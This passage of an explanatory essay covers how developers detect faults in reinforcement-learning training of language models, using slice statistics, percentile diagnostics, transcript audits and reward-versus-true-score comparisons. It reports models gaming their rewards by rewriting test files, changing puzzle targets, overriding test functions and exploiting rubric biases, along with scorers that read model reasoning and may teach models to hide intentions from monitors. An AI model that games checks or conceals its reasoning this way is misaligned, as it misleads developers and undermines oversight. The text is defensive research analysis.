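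If every success turned a fail into a pass, the mean rose by 0.0001, less than a hundredth of the standard error in the illustrative batch. Someone reading 300 random transcripts would have had about a 3% chance of seeing a success. Anthropic still considered the behavior highly concerning. A fault affects the mean reward only through the reward it gains or loses, however much harm the same act could do outside training.

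### Faults in one slice

A fault can be common in one part of the training mix and absent from the rest. Suppose the pass rate falls from 60% to 40% in a part that makes up 2.5% of rollouts, which was the Nerdy personality's share of ChatGPT's responses. Over 40 batches of 1,024 rollouts, the overall mean falls by about two standard errors, which is easy to dismiss. The mean for the affected part, which has 1,024 of those rollouts, falls by about 13 standard errors.

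Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes long runs in which instability built up in the text that models wrote after tool calls, while the overall loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence stayed steady. By the time such a problem shows up in the overall figures, developers may have few ways left to rescue the run.

The diagnosis starts from a number for each token:

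r = log(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model)

A KL curve plots roughly the average of r over all tokens. Microsoft instead plotted the 95th percentile of the absolute value of r, which only 5% of tokens exceed, separately for text-only contexts and for text after a tool call. In a small reproduction with an open model, the text-only figure stayed fairly stable or fell, while the figure for text after tool calls rose steadily.

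Microsoft's explanation is that a tool's output can put the model in a situation unfamiliar to the reference model. The reference model then gives very low probabilities to some of the tokens the current model writes, and dividing by those probabilities produces very large ratios. The noise in the update grows with the average squared ratio, so a few such tokens can dominate it. Suppose 99 tokens in 100 have a ratio of 1 and the other has a ratio of 30. The average log ratio is only 0.034, which would hardly show on a KL curve, but the average squared ratio rises from 1 to about 10. The problem gets worse as training continues because more of the text comes after tool calls.

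Microsoft needed both the percentile and the slices. If 40% of all tokens come after a tool call and 8% of those have extreme ratios, the extreme tokens are 3.2% of the total. Because that is under 5%, the overall 95th percentile would barely change, but the 95th percentile for tokens after tool calls would rise sharply.

The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the reproduction was short and Microsoft designed it to make the pattern clear, not to estimate its size. The best support for the explanation is that the extreme ratios stopped growing when the researchers constrained what the tools could return. Microsoft does not describe what the unstable models wrote, so it is unclear whether someone reading the transcripts would have noticed a problem. In this case a better statistic revealed it, and Hugging Face has since added Microsoft's diagnostic software to its training library.

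Tracking every possible slice produces false alarms. If each slice's alarm has a 5% chance of going off when nothing is wrong, a developer who tracks 100 healthy slices will get about five false alarms at every check.

### Faults that raise the score

A widespread exploit raises the mean reward, just as real learning does. On most tasks, nobody has a better measure of performance to compare with the reward, so researchers have built artificial tasks in which they can calculate true performance and withhold it from training.

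In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a number puzzle in which it must write an expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. The puzzle is in one program file and the test is in another, and the model can rewrite both. The training reward depended on whether the test passed, with a basic reward for formatting. The researchers also checked each expression against the original puzzle, but they didn't use that result in training.

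Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. They hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but within 100 steps some models had begun to exploit the test. In two Qwen models, with seven and eight billion parameters, the cheating rate peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. The training reward climbed while the true score collapsed. Only the true score curve showed the problem, and that score is usually unavailable.

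Llama 3.1 8B went through the same training but almost never cheated, so a developer can't assume that an exploit absent from one model's run will be absent from another's.

Counting one obvious form of cheating, such as edits to the test file, is not a reliable substitute for the true score. It would have worked for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which rewrote the test in nearly all of its cheating rollouts, but not for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which cheated about 60% of the time without touching the test. The smaller model changed the target in the puzzle file to a number it could reach.

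Another group of researchers built a benchmark from LeetCode programming problems and trained Qwen3-4B on it with GRPO for 200 steps. The prompt named the function that would test the answer, and a deliberate loophole let the model replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Before training, the model did or attempted this in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training, about 79% of its answers to evaluation problems passed only its own tests.

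Replacing the tests earned the same reward as writing a correct program, so the average reward must have risen as the trick spread. In another 14% of answers, the model replaced the tests although its program was correct. This did not change the reward, so the reward could not reveal it. Towards the end of some runs, the model gave fewer of these answers and more in which the program was wrong as well. Both kinds passed, so the reward did not fall as the model lost the ability to solve the problems, or at least the habit of solving them.

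The researchers also counted attempts to replace the tests. This count exposed the fault, but it rose together with successful cheating, so it gave no clear early warning. Even at the starting rate, though, 256 rollouts per step would have produced about 23 attempts in the first 100 steps. An automated reviewer that caught a few of them could have alerted the team before the trick became common.

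Such a reviewer has to stay accurate as the model changes. When the same researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the answers, it identified cheating with 67% accuracy on prepared examples but only about 50% during training.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the experiment with the planted word bias, extends the test to open-ended answers, where a language model scores each response against a list of criteria. The bias was a fixed bonus:

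training reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The team ran each one on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478.

The training reward kept climbing in all six, and the only warning sign was its growing gap from the clean score. Even with both scores, the researchers could not always tell exactly when the problem started. They estimated the start by requiring both the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature to pass set thresholds, and they tried 12 pairs of thresholds. For the format bias on one dataset, the estimate ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the pair.

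The timing depended on how often the feature already accompanied good answers. For the first 60 steps, the researchers divided the feature's odds of appearing in a good answer by its odds of appearing in a poor one. On the instruction-following dataset, this ratio was 1.09 for the favored words, which the model began to exploit at step 116, and 0.53 for self-praise, which it began to exploit at step 478. A feature that accompanies good answers probably spreads sooner because training reinforces it along with whatever made the answers good. Such a feature could also be harder to spot, since the reward and answer quality may at first rise together.

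Reading transcripts helps developers find faults that raise the score, but some of these faults look like good work there too. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test of a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking. The monitor caught about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue if they had appeared in training. The hacks it missed or caught unreliably included doing only the part of a task that would be graded, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. The same confidence may persuade a reviewer who doesn't know the right answer.

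### Faults that grow between releases

Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which can hide a fault that grows gradually. Suppose a verbal habit appears in 20 of every 100,000 replies and becomes 50% more common with each release. After four releases it appears in about 101, five times as many, but no comparison has shown an increase of more than 34. Mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models also became more common over several releases. Developers would see the accumulated change if they also compared every new model with the same old one.

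As with the goblins, a fault can pass to a new model through training examples that an older one wrote. The example solutions in *Countdown-Code* came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed the test and discarded the rest, as is common practice. Some of the cheating solutions passed, so nearly 190 of the final 15,599 solutions were cheats.

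Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning. After imitating those solutions it still hardly cheated, so a check at that stage would have found little wrong. But the imitation had prepared it to exploit the test once reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing so. In further experiments on three smaller models, the researchers used 2,000 examples each time and varied the share that cheated. Cheating began later when that share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

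The best time to catch this fault was before either stage of training. Someone who read 100 random examples from the original set would have had about a 70% chance of finding at least one cheat.

### When the scorer sees the reasoning

The faults in these experiments left some trace in what the models wrote, even if it was rare or misleading. But a fault in the scorer's input may leave no recognisable trace in the text.

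In the same April report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes were in computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering environments. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not say how it found the error.

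A transcript contains the reasoning whether or not the scorer was shown it, so reading the transcript can't reveal the exposure. The mean could also barely change. If 8% of episodes were exposed and the scorer took 0.1 off the reward in 5% of those because of something in the reasoning, the mean would fall by 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.0004. Over time the model might learn to leave out of its reasoning whatever the scorer penalized, as OpenAI's model did when flagged reasoning lowered its reward.

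The effect of this exposure is uncertain. In a comment on Redwood Research's critique, one reader argued that a scorer that checks only whether an office task is complete should not be affected by the reasoning. Another replied that a reward model might well give a lower score when the reasoning states an intention to cheat. Anthropic's report gives the second argument some support, because the scorers that received the reasoning included preference models in some cases. Anthropic thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to reason without revealing its thoughts or to keep secrets, but did not know by how much.

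Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gives new estimates of the share of episodes that had leaked reasoning and were used in training. The figure was 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz treats these as lower bounds and as worse news than before. The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, perhaps because it leaves out episodes that never contributed to training, but the list of affected models is longer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the leaks made it substantially harder for a monitor to detect misbehavior from Mythos Preview's reasoning.

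Redwood Research proposed an audit of 100 random examples. It would almost certainly have missed an earlier leak in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. The audit would have had at most about a 1% chance of including an affected sample.

Redwood Research also suggests a check that software could run on a much larger scale. The software would change only the reasoning in a finished rollout and score it again. If the reward changes by more than the scorer's normal variation, the scorer has access to the reasoning. The replacement reasoning should include an admission of cheating, because a scorer that reacts only to such admissions would give the same reward to two innocent pieces of reasoning. Redwood estimates, in an account it calls speculative, that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

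Anthropic believed it had removed almost all the leaks, then found more "in further analysis". It does not explain in the August passage what that analysis involved.
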